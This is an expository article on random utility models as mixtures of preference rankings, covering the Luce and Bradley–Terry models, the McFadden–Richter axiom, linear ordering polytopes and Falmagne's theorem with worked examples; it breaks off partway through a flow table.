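# Random utility as a mixture of preference rankings, and how far choice data identify the mixture

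## Choice probabilities and mixtures of rankings

Economists and psychologists use the random utility model to explain why people who face the same options choose differently, and in what proportions. Each person ranks the options from best to worst and picks the best one available. Rankings differ from person to person, and the share of the population that holds each ranking determines how often people pick each option. The model suits choices between separate alternatives, such as occupations or means of travel. An observer usually sees only how often people pick each option. Inferring people's rankings from these frequencies is harder than predicting the frequencies from the rankings, and much of the theory is about how far it can be done.

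The idea comes from the psychology of perception. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone considered people who compare weights or samples of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two samples repeatedly does not always reach the same verdict, so Thurstone modelled the perceived quality of each sample as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical value. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, brought the idea into economics and asked what conditions choice frequencies must satisfy if random orderings produce them. Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, recounts how psychologists, decision theorists and mathematicians then worked on the question largely separately. This is probably why the same object has several names, including "random ranking" and "stochastic preference".

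### The model

X is a finite set of options, and a menu A is the non-empty subset of X on offer on one occasion. The choice probability P_A(x) is the share of the population that picks option x from menu A, and these shares add up to one on each menu. A ranking is a strict, complete and transitive ordering of X, which means it lists all the options from best to worst without ties. Three options allow six rankings, four allow 24 and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

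A mixture ν gives each ranking π a weight ν(π), which is the share of the population that holds it. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. The random utility model is the hypothesis that a single mixture generates the choice probabilities on every menu. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, writes this as one equation, which must hold for every menu A and every option x in it:

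P_A(x) = Σ ν(π), summed over the rankings π that put x first in A.

Suppose a canteen serves apples (a), bananas (b) and cherries (c). Half of the customers rank them a, b, c from best to worst. Another 30% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 20% rank them c, a, b. When all three fruits are there, each group takes its favourite. When the cherries run out, the third group falls back on apples, so the apples' share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The other menus work the same way:

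| Menu | Picks a | Picks b | Picks c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a, b | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| b, c | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a, c | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

Everyone in the canteen keeps the same ranking throughout. The choices differ between rows only because people whose favourite is missing take the next fruit on their list.

### One population or one changeable person

*Stochastic Choice* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) gives two interpretations of the weights in a mixture. In the first, people in a large population have stable but different preferences, and the observer lacks data on individuals. For example, a wine store knows how many customers bought Italian wine and a cheese store knows how many bought French cheese, but neither knows which combinations of wine and cheese individual customers bought. In the second, the observer watches one person, whose ranking varies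 from one occasion to the next, for long enough to estimate how often that person chooses each option.

The second reading is plausible. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, held that common experience and experiments both show people choosing differently from the same options even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite a 1997 experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects failed to repeat their choice when offered the same set again.

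Thurstone already had both versions, with a single observer judging each pair many times in his Case I and a group of observers judging each pair once in his Case II. He was warier about the group because he needed perceived quality to follow a normal distribution across its members, and he thought this was safe to assume only if prejudices had not left the group "split in some curious way". A mixture of rankings does not need this condition, since it can represent a split group by putting weight on opposed rankings.

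The population reading appeals to economists because everyone in the population can be perfectly consistent, as classical economics requires, and the only randomness is in who is sampled. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that a person who draws a new utility function for every choice is "formally equivalent" to an experimenter who draws people at random from a varied population and offers each a single choice.

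The equivalence holds for the choice probabilities on each menu separately, but would fail if the observer could follow the same person from one menu to another. In the canteen, a customer with a fixed ranking who takes a banana over an apple must belong to the second group, and will certainly take cherries over an apple the next day. A customer who drew a new ranking each morning from the same mixture would take the cherries only half the time, even though the table above is the same in both cases.

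Both readings assume that the mixture stays the same from menu to menu. In the population reading, the people who face one menu must resemble the people who face another. This fails if a canteen adds cherries and so attracts more cherry lovers. In the individual reading, the menu must not affect which ranking the person draws. Contrast effects, which Thurstone discussed, can violate this because one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. If such an effect makes the order of two options depend on a third, no single mixture will describe choices from all the menus.

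Without the assumption, each menu could have its own mixture, and the model would fit any choice probabilities. For each option x in a menu A, one could put weight P_A(x) on some ranking with x at the top. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) makes the same point about models in which a product category contains different goods on different occasions. If preferences may depend on what the category contains, the distribution over rankings can vary with the menu and the model becomes unfalsifiable.

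### From utilities to rankings

The name "random utility" comes from a slightly different formulation. A utility function gives each option a number, and the chooser takes the option with the highest number. In a random utility model, these numbers are random: the utility of option x is U(x) = V(x) + ε(x), where V(x) is an average and ε(x) is a random term. For choices from a finite set, this model is no more general than a mixture of rankings, even though there are infinitely many utility functions and only finitely many rankings.

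Saito's proof groups the utility functions by how they rank the options. With three options, one group contains all the functions that rank them a, b, c, another contains all those that rank them a, c, b, and so on. All the functions in a group lead to the same choice from any given menu. If each ranking's weight is the total probability of its group, the mixture of rankings therefore gives the same choice probabilities as the random utilities. Conversely, any ranking can be turned into a utility function by assigning higher numbers to better-ranked options.

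A utility function that gives two options the same number doesn't correspond to any strict ranking. Saito defines P_A(x) as the probability that x has at least as much utility as everything else in A. If ties had positive probability on a two-option menu, they would count towards both options, and the two choice probabilities would add up to more than one. Since they must add up to exactly one, ties have probability zero. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists two ways to allow ties: adding a rule for breaking them, or recording the whole set of best options instead of a single choice.

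Sorting people into bins by ranking ignores how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers apples to bananas and someone who detests bananas are in the same bin if they rank the fruits in the same order, and we cannot tell them apart using any data on choices from these menus.

### Luce, logit and Bradley–Terry

Applied researchers seldom use the general model, because a mixture of rankings of ten options has millions of weights and they want a model they can estimate. They usually use one that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option x has a positive score w(x), and the probability of choosing x from menu A is w(x) divided by the sum of the scores of all options in A.

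The Luce model is characterized by independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. The canteen's shares violate this property, because the odds of apples over bananas are 7 to 3 without cherries on the menu and 5 to 3 with them. Luce scores of 5 for apples, 3 for bananas and 2 for cherries reproduce the shares on the full menu exactly, but they imply that 71% of customers would choose apples over cherries, when the true figure is 50%.

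Every Luce model is a random utility model. Block and Marschak proved this without constructing the utilities, and later authors found an explicit construction, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out. Let V(x) be the logarithm of w(x), and let the random terms be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Then e^(−U(x)) is exponentially distributed with rate w(x), and the option with the highest utility has the smallest e^(−U(x)). Among independent exponential variables, each is the smallest with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's formula. McFadden showed that if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution (which he called Weibull, as was then common) yields this formula.

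The Luce model becomes the multinomial logit model of applied economics when V(x) is a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as the price and duration of a journey. When choices are restricted to pairs, the Luce model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a to b is 1/(1 + e^(−(V(a) − V(b)))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that AI developers use the Bradley–Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Replacing the Gumbel random terms with normally distributed ones gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

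The standard objection to the Luce model is the red bus/blue bus problem, which goes back to a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose that commuters split evenly between a train and a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Commuters choosing between the two buses split evenly, as do those choosing between the blue bus and the train. Because every pair splits evenly, all three options have equal scores in a Luce model, and each gets a third of the commuters. The train's share therefore falls from a half to a third, whereas one would expect it to stay at about half, with the buses sharing the rest.

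A mixture of rankings has no trouble with this. Give a quarter of the weight to each of these four rankings:

- train, red bus, blue bus
- train, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, train
- blue bus, red bus, train

Under the mixture, each option in any pair is chosen half the time, and on the full menu the train is chosen half the time and each bus a quarter. This happens because the two buses are always adjacent in people's rankings, which a single score per option cannot represent. McFadden, whose version of the example used a pony and two bicycles, concluded more generally that any model based only on average utilities, ignoring how similar the options are, will have this fault. A Thurstone–Mosteller model with independent random terms has it, as does Luce's model. Allowing the random terms of similar options to be correlated solves the problem, but in 1976 McFadden thought the computation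 impractical for more than four options.

Another reason to use the general model is that it can describe heterogeneous populations. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* observes that when several groups each follow their own Thurstone–Mosteller model, the average of their choice probabilities may not fit any Thurstone–Mosteller model. But if each group is described by a mixture of rankings, the pooled population is too.

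### Existence and identification

McFadden represents the model with a table that has a column for each ranking and a row for each combination of a menu and an option in it. An entry is 1 if the option is ranked highest in its menu under that column's ranking, and 0 otherwise. The choice probabilities form one more column, and the random utility model holds exactly when this column is a weighted average of the others.

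Choice probabilities are rationalizable if at least one set of weights on the rankings reproduces them. The weights are identified if only one set does, which rationalizability does not guarantee.

Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, gives a small example in which existence fails. Three quarters of a population choose a over b, three quarters choose b over c, and three quarters choose c over a. Anyone who ranks c above a has to fit b in somewhere, and wherever it goes, that person ranks c above b or b above a. But only a quarter of the population prefers c to b, and only a quarter prefers b to a. Together they make up at most half of the population, and the data require three quarters. No mixture fits. (The McFadden–Richter axiom is the general condition of which this is an instance.)

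If every pair of options splits evenly, equal weights of one sixth on all six rankings fit the data, as Border points out. So does a population in which half the people rank the options a, b, c and the other half have the opposite ranking, c, b, a. Pairwise choices therefore can't distinguish these two populations. Choices from the full menu would, because each option would get a third of the choices in the first population, while nobody would choose b in the second.

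How far choice data identify the mixture of rankings depends on which menus the observer has seen. Complete data cover every possible menu, while limited data cover only some. Pairwise data, an important limited case, cover the menus with two options. The difference in the number of menus between pairwise and complete data grows quickly as options are added. Ten options form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more, and hardly anyone collects data on all of those.

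With complete data on three options, subtraction is enough to recover the mixture. In the canteen, 70% of customers take apples when there are no cherries and 50% take them when there are. The difference, 20% of customers, must be those who rank cherries first and apples second. The same subtraction gives the weights of the other five rankings. Block and Marschak knew that this always works with three options. Turansick notes that with four or more options, even complete data are generally consistent with more than one mixture.

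The choice frequencies observed in a survey estimate the choice probabilities, with sampling error that shrinks toward zero as the number of observations grows. But more observations of the same menus cannot distinguish two mixtures that imply the same choice probabilities on every one of those menus.

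## The McFadden–Richter axiom

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out a general condition for the existence of a mixture in 1971 and published it in 1990, under the name Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference. McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, which is also the first chapter of *Rationality and Equilibrium*, edited by Aliprantis, Matzkin and colleagues, states it in terms of trials. A trial consists of a menu A and a subset C of that menu. A person passes the trial if their choice from A lies in C, so the share of the population that passes is P_A(C), the sum of the choice probabilities of the options in C. The axiom is that for every finite list of trials (A₁, C₁), …, (Aₘ, Cₘ), in which the same trial may appear more than once,

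P_A₁(C₁) + … + P_Aₘ(Cₘ) ≤ the largest number of these trials that any single ranking passes.

Choice probabilities are rationalizable exactly when this holds for every list of trials on the observed menus.

Three trials in the canteen illustrate the bound: apples from the menu of apples and bananas, bananas from bananas and cherries, and cherries from apples and cherries. The shares are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The ranking apples, bananas, cherries passes the first two trials and fails the third. No ranking passes all three, since it would have to put apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples. The bound is therefore 2, and the sum of the shares exactly equals it, so the shares only just satisfy the bound.

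Every mixture satisfies the axiom. If a mixture generates the choice probabilities, their sum over a list of trials is the average number of trials that members of the population pass, and this average can't exceed the highest number that any member passes. Border proves this direction just by writing out the average.

Border also connects the axiom to the strong axiom of revealed preference, the standard consistency condition for one person's choices. Suppose all the choice probabilities are 0 or 1, and the choices form a cycle: x₁ is chosen when x₂ is available, x₂ when x₃ is available, and so on up to xₙ when x₁ is available. The n choice probabilities add up to n, but a ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of these choices. The axiom therefore rules out such cycles, as the strong axiom does.

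### Adding an option to a menu

One consequence of the axiom is regularity: adding an option to a menu can't raise the share of any option that was already there. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in the *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"*, derive it from a short list of trials. Let D be a menu that contains x and y. A person passes the first trial by choosing x from D, and the second by choosing anything except x from the menu that remains when y is removed. Someone who ranks x above everything else in D still does so when y is gone, so no ranking passes both trials. The axiom then gives

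P_D(x) + (1 − P_D∖{y}(x)) ≤ 1,

which means that P_D(x) is at most P_D∖{y}(x).

A decoy effect violates regularity. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose an apple when the alternative is a banana. The shop then adds a bruised apple at the same price as the good one, which makes the good apple look like a bargain, and 60% of customers now choose the good apple. Consider the trials "good apple from the larger menu" and "banana from the smaller menu", which have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. No ranking passes both trials, so under any mixture of rankings their probabilities would sum to at most 1. Here they sum to 1.1, so no mixture fits.

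This argument holds only if the same population faces both menus. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) notes that platforms, brokers and retailers often target menus using predictions of what a consumer will choose. If the shop showed the bruised apple mainly to people it expected to buy apples, the good apple's share would be higher on the larger menu even if everyone had a fixed ranking. A violation is therefore evidence against fixed rankings only if people's preferences did not influence which menu they saw.

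### Cyclic majorities

Regularity is necessary for a mixture to exist, but not sufficient. It does not restrict pairwise data, because no two-option menu contains another. Border's family of pairwise examples shows what the axiom adds. In each example, a share α of the population prefers x to y, an equal share prefers y to z, and an equal share prefers z to x. The previous section's example of data without a mixture had α = 3/4.

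Consider the trials x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Their probabilities add up to 3α and no ranking passes more than two of them, so α can be at most 2/3. The opposite three choices give 3(1 − α) ≤ 2, so α must be at least 1/3. Between these limits, Border gives a mixture that works:

| Rankings, best to worst | Weight of each | Weight at α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, y, z; y, z, x; z, x, y | α − 1/3 | 4/15 |
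| x, z, y; y, x, z; z, y, x | 2/3 − α | 1/15 |

For the first pair, the people who prefer x to y are those with the rankings x, y, z and z, x, y from the first row and x, z, y from the second. Their weights add up to 2(α − 1/3) + (2/3 − α), which is α. The other two pairs work the same way.

At α = 0.6 the majorities form a cycle even though everyone in the population has a transitive ranking. A cycle of majorities is therefore not evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences, unless the majorities are too large. They are too large at α = 0.8, where the three choice probabilities add up to 2.4, above the axiom's limit of 2. The formula in the second row would then give each ranking a weight of −2/15, and because the data violate the axiom, no other set of weights will work either.

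### Rankings as corners

The axiom has a simple geometric meaning. In McFadden's table from the previous section, each ranking is a list of zeros and ones, with an entry for every option on every menu, and rationalizable choice probabilities are a weighted average of these lists. If we treat the lists as points, the set of all their weighted averages is their convex hull. Because there are finitely many lists, this hull is a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

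For pairwise choices among three options, we can draw the polytope. The data are the shares of people who prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so each dataset is a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings. For example, the ranking x, y, z is the point (1, 1, 0). The other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), represent cyclic preferences, which the model does not allow. The rationalizable points are therefore what remains of the cube after cutting off these two corners, the first along the plane where the three shares add up to 2 and the second along the plane where they add up to 1.

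As α rises from 0 to 1, the point in Border's example moves along the diagonal from one missing corner to the other. It enters the polytope at α = 1/3 and leaves it at α = 2/3. The canteen's shares (0.7, 0.8, 0.5) lie on one of the cuts.

The same construction works if other rules of choice take the place of rankings as the corners, which a later section takes up.

### Stoye's proof

We have seen that every mixture satisfies the axiom. It is less obvious that all choice probabilities satisfying the axiom come from a mixture. Earlier proofs of this were several pages long or relied on intermediate results, but Stoye (2019) proves it in one paragraph in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*.

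Let Π be the list of observed choice probabilities, and let R be the list of zeros and ones for some ranking. We can write a trial as a list T of the same length, with ones at the options in C on the menu A and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying T and Π entry by entry and adding the results gives T·Π, the probability of passing the trial. Likewise, T·R is 1 if the ranking passes and 0 if it fails.

A collection of trials affects the axiom only through the sum of its lists. This sum has non-negative whole numbers as entries, and any list of non-negative whole numbers is the sum of some collection of trials. The axiom is therefore equivalent to the condition that

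T·Π ≤ the maximum of T·R over all rankings

for every T whose entries are non-negative whole numbers. Stoye then shows that the same inequality must hold for a wider and wider class of T:

1. If the entries of T are fractions, multiply T by a common denominator. Both sides grow by the same factor, and the entries are now whole numbers.
2. If the entries are non-negative real numbers, approximate them by fractions. The inequality holds for each approximation, so it holds in the limit.
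3. If some entries are negative, add the same constant c to every entry. The choice probabilities on each menu add up to 1, so with J menus the entries of Π add up to J. The entries of each R also add up to J, because a ranking picks one option per menu. Both sides of the inequality therefore grow by cJ, and a large enough c removes all the negative entries.
4. The inequality now holds for every list T of real numbers. If Π were outside the polytope, a flat surface (a hyperplane) would separate the two. Taking T perpendicular to this surface and pointing towards Π would make T·Π larger than T·R for every ranking, which contradicts the inequality. So Π is in the polytope, and a mixture exists.

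The third step is the new one. Trials can only reward choices, whereas a separating surface may face in a direction that penalizes some of them, but the axiom still detects violations in such directions. Border's example at α = 0.2 shows why. Let T have −1 at the three choices x over y, y over z and z over x, and 0 at the opposite choices. Then T·Π is −0.6. Every ranking agrees with at least one of the three choices, so no ranking scores more than −1, and the data violate the inequality. Adding 1 to all six entries turns the penalties into zeros and puts ones at the opposite choices. T·Π becomes 2.4 and the highest score of any ranking becomes 2, so ordinary trials can detect the violation.

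Border's own proof uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions. It deals with negative entries one menu at a time, because a penalty for choosing x from a menu has the same effect as a reward for choosing anything else from it. He calls the proof "a bit disappointing" because it does not use the intuition behind the cyclic example.

### Limited data and long lists of inequalities

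The axiom applies to any collection of menus, since the trials involve only menus that the observer has seen. Falmagne's conditions, covered in the next section, are easier to write down but need more data. As McFadden's chapter explains, an observer who has seen a menu must also have seen every menu that contains it. The conditions therefore can't be applied to paired comparisons alone, or to data on what consumers buy at a handful of different prices.

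There are infinitely many lists of trials, but only finitely many need to be checked. A polytope with finitely many corners has finitely many faces, and a point is inside if it is on the inner side of each face. Because the corners consist of zeros and ones, whole numbers can describe the direction of each face, so each face corresponds to a finite list of trials. Stoye calls these lists "essential".

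One could in principle compute the essential lists once for a given set of menus and apply them to every new data set. But Stoye notes that finding a polytope's faces from its corners usually takes too much computation.

Border describes a way to check a single data set without knowing the faces. He chooses non-negative weights on the rankings so that the choice probabilities they imply never exceed the observed ones and the total shortfall is as small as possible. This is a linear program, which the standard simplex method can solve, starting with a weight of zero on every ranking. If the smallest total shortfall is zero, the weights form a mixture that fits the data. Otherwise, the solution to the dual (a companion problem with one variable for each constraint in the original) gives a list of trials that violates the axiom. The program can be very large because it has a variable for every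 ranking, or 3.6 million for ten options. The method also requires exact choice probabilities, whereas a real sample contains sampling error.

### The linear ordering polytope

Pairwise data are the case that mathematicians have studied most. The polytope for them is the linear ordering polytope. Write p(x, y) for the share of people who prefer x to y. For any three options, the triangle inequality is

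p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2,

which is the inequality from Border's example without the assumption that the three shares are equal. Each set of three options gives two triangle inequalities, one for each direction round the cycle. With five options there are 20 of them.

T. Dridi proved in 1980 that the triangle inequalities, non-negativity of the shares, and the condition p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1 describe the polytope completely if and only if there are at most five options. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) restates the theorem and surveys the many other families of inequalities that appear with more options.

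An example with six options, x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃, shows that the triangle inequalities can all hold even when no mixture of rankings fits the data. Everyone prefers each y to the two x's with a different number, so y₁ beats x₂ and x₃, for example. All other pairs split evenly. Every triangle inequality holds, because the largest sum around any three options is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. But someone who preferred x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂ would also prefer y₁ to x₂ and y₂ to x₁, which makes a cycle. The same is true for any two of the numbers, so each person can prefer an x to the y with the same number for at most one of the three. The shares of people who prefer x₁ to y₁, x₂ to y₂ and x₃ to y₃ can therefore add up to at most 1. In the data they add up to 1.5, so no mixture fits.

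This example violates the 3-fence inequality of Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, from *Facets of the Linear Ordering Polytope*. The inequality limits the sum of nine pairwise shares to 7. Six are the shares for a y over an x with a different number, and three are the shares for an x over the y with the same number. In the example the sum is 7.5. Michael Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne found these inequalities independently, in a 1978 manuscript whose title calls it a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak.

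The table gives the number of inequalities in a complete description. The counts for six or more options come from *Linear ordering polytope*, an entry in SMAPO, an online catalogue of polytopes.

| Options | Rankings | Inequalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 488,875,156 (conjectured) |

Some doubt that anyone will find a manageable description that covers every number of options. For pairwise data, even the right-hand side of the axiom is hard to compute when the list of trials is long. Computing it means finding the ranking that agrees with as many of the listed choices as possible. This is the linear ordering problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

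These gaps have affected experiments. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) describe testing whether people's preferences are transitive as one of the most important uses of such models. When Michel Regenwetter and Clintin Davis-Stober tested a related model that allows ties in 2012, they used only five options because nobody fully understood the model's polytope for more than five.

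Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the problem by adding variables. They represent each order as a path through a network, so that a mixture becomes a flow divided among the paths. For rankings, the network can have a node for each subset of the options, and each step of a path adds the next option in the ranking. With eight options this network has 1,024 links. The only inequalities require the flow on each link to be nonnegative, so about a thousand inequalities and some equations replace nearly half a billion inequalities.

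### Is the axiom interpretable?

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, complain that the axiom and its relatives are "difficult to interpret" because they restrict arbitrary finite collections of menus. Their supplement explains that this matters because economists improve a theory by looking for violations and then generalizing it to accommodate them, and for this they need axioms that suggest experiments. To test regularity, for instance, an experimenter can offer a menu, add an option and see whether the share of any original option rises.

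Gul and Pesendorfer's "Random Expected Utility" (2006) studies choices between lotteries and replaces the axiom with four conditions. The first is regularity. The second is that mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The third is that people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. The fourth is a continuity condition. In this setting, the four conditions together are equivalent to the McFadden–Richter axiom.

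However, much of this simplicity comes from the lotteries. A few ordinary options can't be mixed as lotteries can, and regularity is the only one of the four conditions that still restricts choices much. Border's example at α = 0.8 satisfies regularity, but no mixture of rankings produces it.

Stoye replies that the axiom describes separating hyperplanes. Each list of trials gives a direction in which the data might lie outside the polytope, and the axiom rules this out for every list. This clarifies the mathematics but does not tell an experimenter which lists to try. Individual violations are often easier to understand than the axiom as a whole. In both the cyclic example and the six-option example, the probabilities of a few choices add up to more than the number of those choices that any single ranking can produce.

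A violation can also be read as a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone sells a ticket for each trial, priced at the choice probability, that pays 1 if a randomly drawn person passes the trial. At α = 0.8 the three tickets in Border's example cost 2.4 together and pay at most 2, whatever ranking the person holds, so the buyer loses at least 0.4. Stephen Clark's 1995 coherency axiom also permits negative weights on the trials, which correspond to selling tickets. It is closely related to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, who is known for this kind of argument. Gul and Pesendorfer find coherency hard to interpret too.

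Turansick (2025), in *An Alternative Approach for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, points to another drawback, which is that one can't state the McFadden–Richter axiom without referring to preferences, since its right-hand side is a maximum over rankings. His alternative also applies when the observer has not seen every menu. It has two ingredients:

- An assignment gives a number a(x, B) to the choice of x from each observed menu B.
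- A capacity gives a number c(A) to every set of options A, observed or not, with c = 0 for the empty set.

The pair (a, c) is locally feasible if, for every set A and every x in A, the numbers a(x, B) for the observed menus B that contain x and lie within A sum to at most c(A) − c(A∖{x}). It is feasible if the sum of P_B(x)·a(x, B) over all observed choices is at most c(X), the capacity of the full set. Choice probabilities are rationalizable exactly when every locally feasible pair is feasible.

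We can apply this to Border's example by assigning 1 to the choices x over y, y over z and z over x, and 0 to the opposite choices. The required capacity is then 0 for a single option, 1 for each pair, and 2 for the full set, which needs one more than a pair. Feasibility requires that 3α be at most 2, as before.

The two agree because, if we build up the capacities from small sets to large ones and keep each as small as possible, c(X) equals the highest total that any single ranking can achieve. The condition can therefore be stated with capacities instead of preferences. This helps with computation, because ten options have 1,024 subsets but about 3.6 million rankings.

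### Choosing more than one option

So far everyone has picked exactly one option from each menu. McFadden's 2005 definitions also allow people to choose several options that they like equally, and define the choice probability of a set C as the probability that all the options a person chooses are in C. Stoye found that the axiom is too weak under these definitions when people may choose several options.

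In his counterexample, the theory permits only people who pick a single option from each menu, but everyone in the data picks the entire menu every time. If C is the whole menu, everyone in the data and everyone the theory permits passes the trial. If C is any smaller set, nobody in the data passes. The sum for the data therefore never exceeds the highest total the theory allows, so the axiom holds even though no mixture of people who pick one option could produce these data.

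Stoye corrects this by treating each subset of the menu as a separate possible outcome. A trial can then be "exactly apples and bananas", which McFadden's definition can't express because it always counts the smaller subsets as well. The proof above then works unchanged, and it also covers people who choose nothing, since the empty set is a possible outcome.

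## Block–Marschak polynomials

When an observer has seen choices from every menu, a fixed set of sums and differences of choice probabilities can replace the axiom's lists of trials. Each one gives the share of people whose rankings have a particular form, and a mixture exists exactly when none of them is negative. Block and Marschak introduced these expressions, which economists call Block–Marschak polynomials.

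Suppose the canteen adds dates (d), and we want to know how many customers rank both cherries and dates above apples, and apples above bananas. The customers who take apples over bananas are a share P_ab(a) of the population. From this we subtract the customers who would still take apples if cherries joined the menu, P_abc(a), and those who would still take apples if dates joined it, P_abd(a). But this subtracts anyone who prefers apples to all the other fruits twice, so we add P_abcd(a) back:

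q(a, {a, b}) = P_ab(a) − P_abc(a) − P_abd(a) + P_abcd(a).

For any menu A and any option x in it, the general formula is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B∖A|) P_B(x), summed over all menus B that contain A.

Here |B∖A| is the number of options in B that are not in A. The sign is plus if this number is even and minus if it is odd.

### From choice probabilities to shares of rankings

If a mixture generates the choice probabilities, q(x, A) is the total weight of the rankings that put everything outside A above x, and x above everything else in A. Saito's proof, taken from Pattanaik and Barbera's *Falmagne and the Rationalizability of Stochastic Choices in Terms of Random Orderings* (1986), uses the inclusion–exclusion principle, which corrects for double counting as we did with the dates.

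Consider one ranking, and let E be the set that contains x and everything the ranking puts below x. A person with this ranking picks x from a menu B exactly when B contains x and lies within E. The ranking therefore adds +1 or −1 to the sum for each menu B that contains A and lies within E. If A does not lie within E, there are no such menus and the ranking adds nothing. If E has k more options than A, the number of menus with i extra options is the binomial coefficient C(k, i), and the ranking's total contribution is

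C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … ± C(k, k) = (1 − 1)^k.

This is 0 whenever k is at least 1, because the positive and negative terms cancel. When k is 0, E equals A and the contribution is 1. So the sum counts only the rankings for which E equals A, once each.

We can also go back from the polynomials to the choice probabilities. Anyone who picks x from A has exactly one set E, and it contains A, so

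P_A(x) = Σ q(x, B), summed over all menus B that contain A.

### Falmagne's theorem

A share of the population can't be negative, so rationalizable choice probabilities never give a negative q(x, A). In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. With complete data, choice probabilities are rationalizable if and only if

q(x, A) ≥ 0 for every menu A and every option x in A.

Sources disagree about who proved the easy direction. Saito's lecture note credits Block and Marschak with all of it, but *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) credits them only with the case where A has two options, and Falmagne with the rest. Pattanaik and Barbera rediscovered the theorem in economics. According to Saito, they did not know of Falmagne's work at the time, though they must have learned of it before publication, since his name is in their paper's title.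 Monderer gave another proof in 1992, based on a theorem from game theory.

The condition is stronger than regularity. Suppose apples and bananas split evenly, and apples keep their share of 0.5 when cherries join the menu, and also when dates join it. When all four fruits are there, each gets 0.25. Apples never gain from an addition, so their shares satisfy regularity. But the polynomial from the start of this section is

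q(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

Customers who choose apples over bananas but something else from the full menu must rank cherries or dates above apples. They would already have left apples when that fruit was added on its own, but apples lost nobody when either fruit was added alone. These choices therefore don't fit a mixture of rankings, under which two new options together can't take more people away from apples than the sum of what each takes alone.

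### Recovering six weights

Consider a second canteen with just apples, bananas and cherries, where the shares on the full menu are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the smaller menus, 60% of customers take apples over bananas, 70% take apples over cherries, and 55% take bananas over cherries. The polynomials for the two-option menus are:

| Ranking, best to worst | Polynomial | Calculation | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
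| a, b, c | q(b, {b, c}) | 0.55 − 0.3 | 0.25 |
| a, c, b | q(c, {b, c}) | 0.45 − 0.2 | 0.25 |
| b, a, c | q(a, {a, c}) | 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| b, c, a | q(c, {a, c}) | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c, a, b | q(a, {a, b}) | 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c, b, a | q(b, {a, b}) | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each of these polynomials is the weight of a single ranking. For example, q(b, {b, c}) is the weight of the ranking that puts apples above bananas and bananas above cherries. Any mixture that fits the data must therefore have these six weights, so the mixture is unique.

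The polynomials for single options add no new information here. The share that ranks apples last is q(a, {a}) = 1 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2, the sum of the weights of b, c, a and c, b, a. With three options, it is therefore enough to check that the six differences in the table are non-negative, which is the regularity condition.

### Fiorini's flow diagram

Falmagne's proof uses recurrence on the number of options, according to *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*. In *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne*, Fiorini (2004) gave a more intuitive proof that treats the polynomials as a flow through a network.

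This network has a node for every subset of the options, like the one in the previous section, but each arrow removes an option instead of adding one. The arrow that removes x from A carries a flow of q(x, A). A path from the full set to the empty set corresponds to a ranking, with the best option removed first. For example, the ranking a, b, c is the path from {a, b, c} to {b, c}, then to {c}, then to the empty set.

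For the second canteen, the flows are:

| Set | Flow in | Flow out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, c} | 1 (the source) | 0.5 to {b, c}; 0.3 to {a, c}; 0.2 to {a, b} |
| {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.25 to {c}; 0.25 to {b} |
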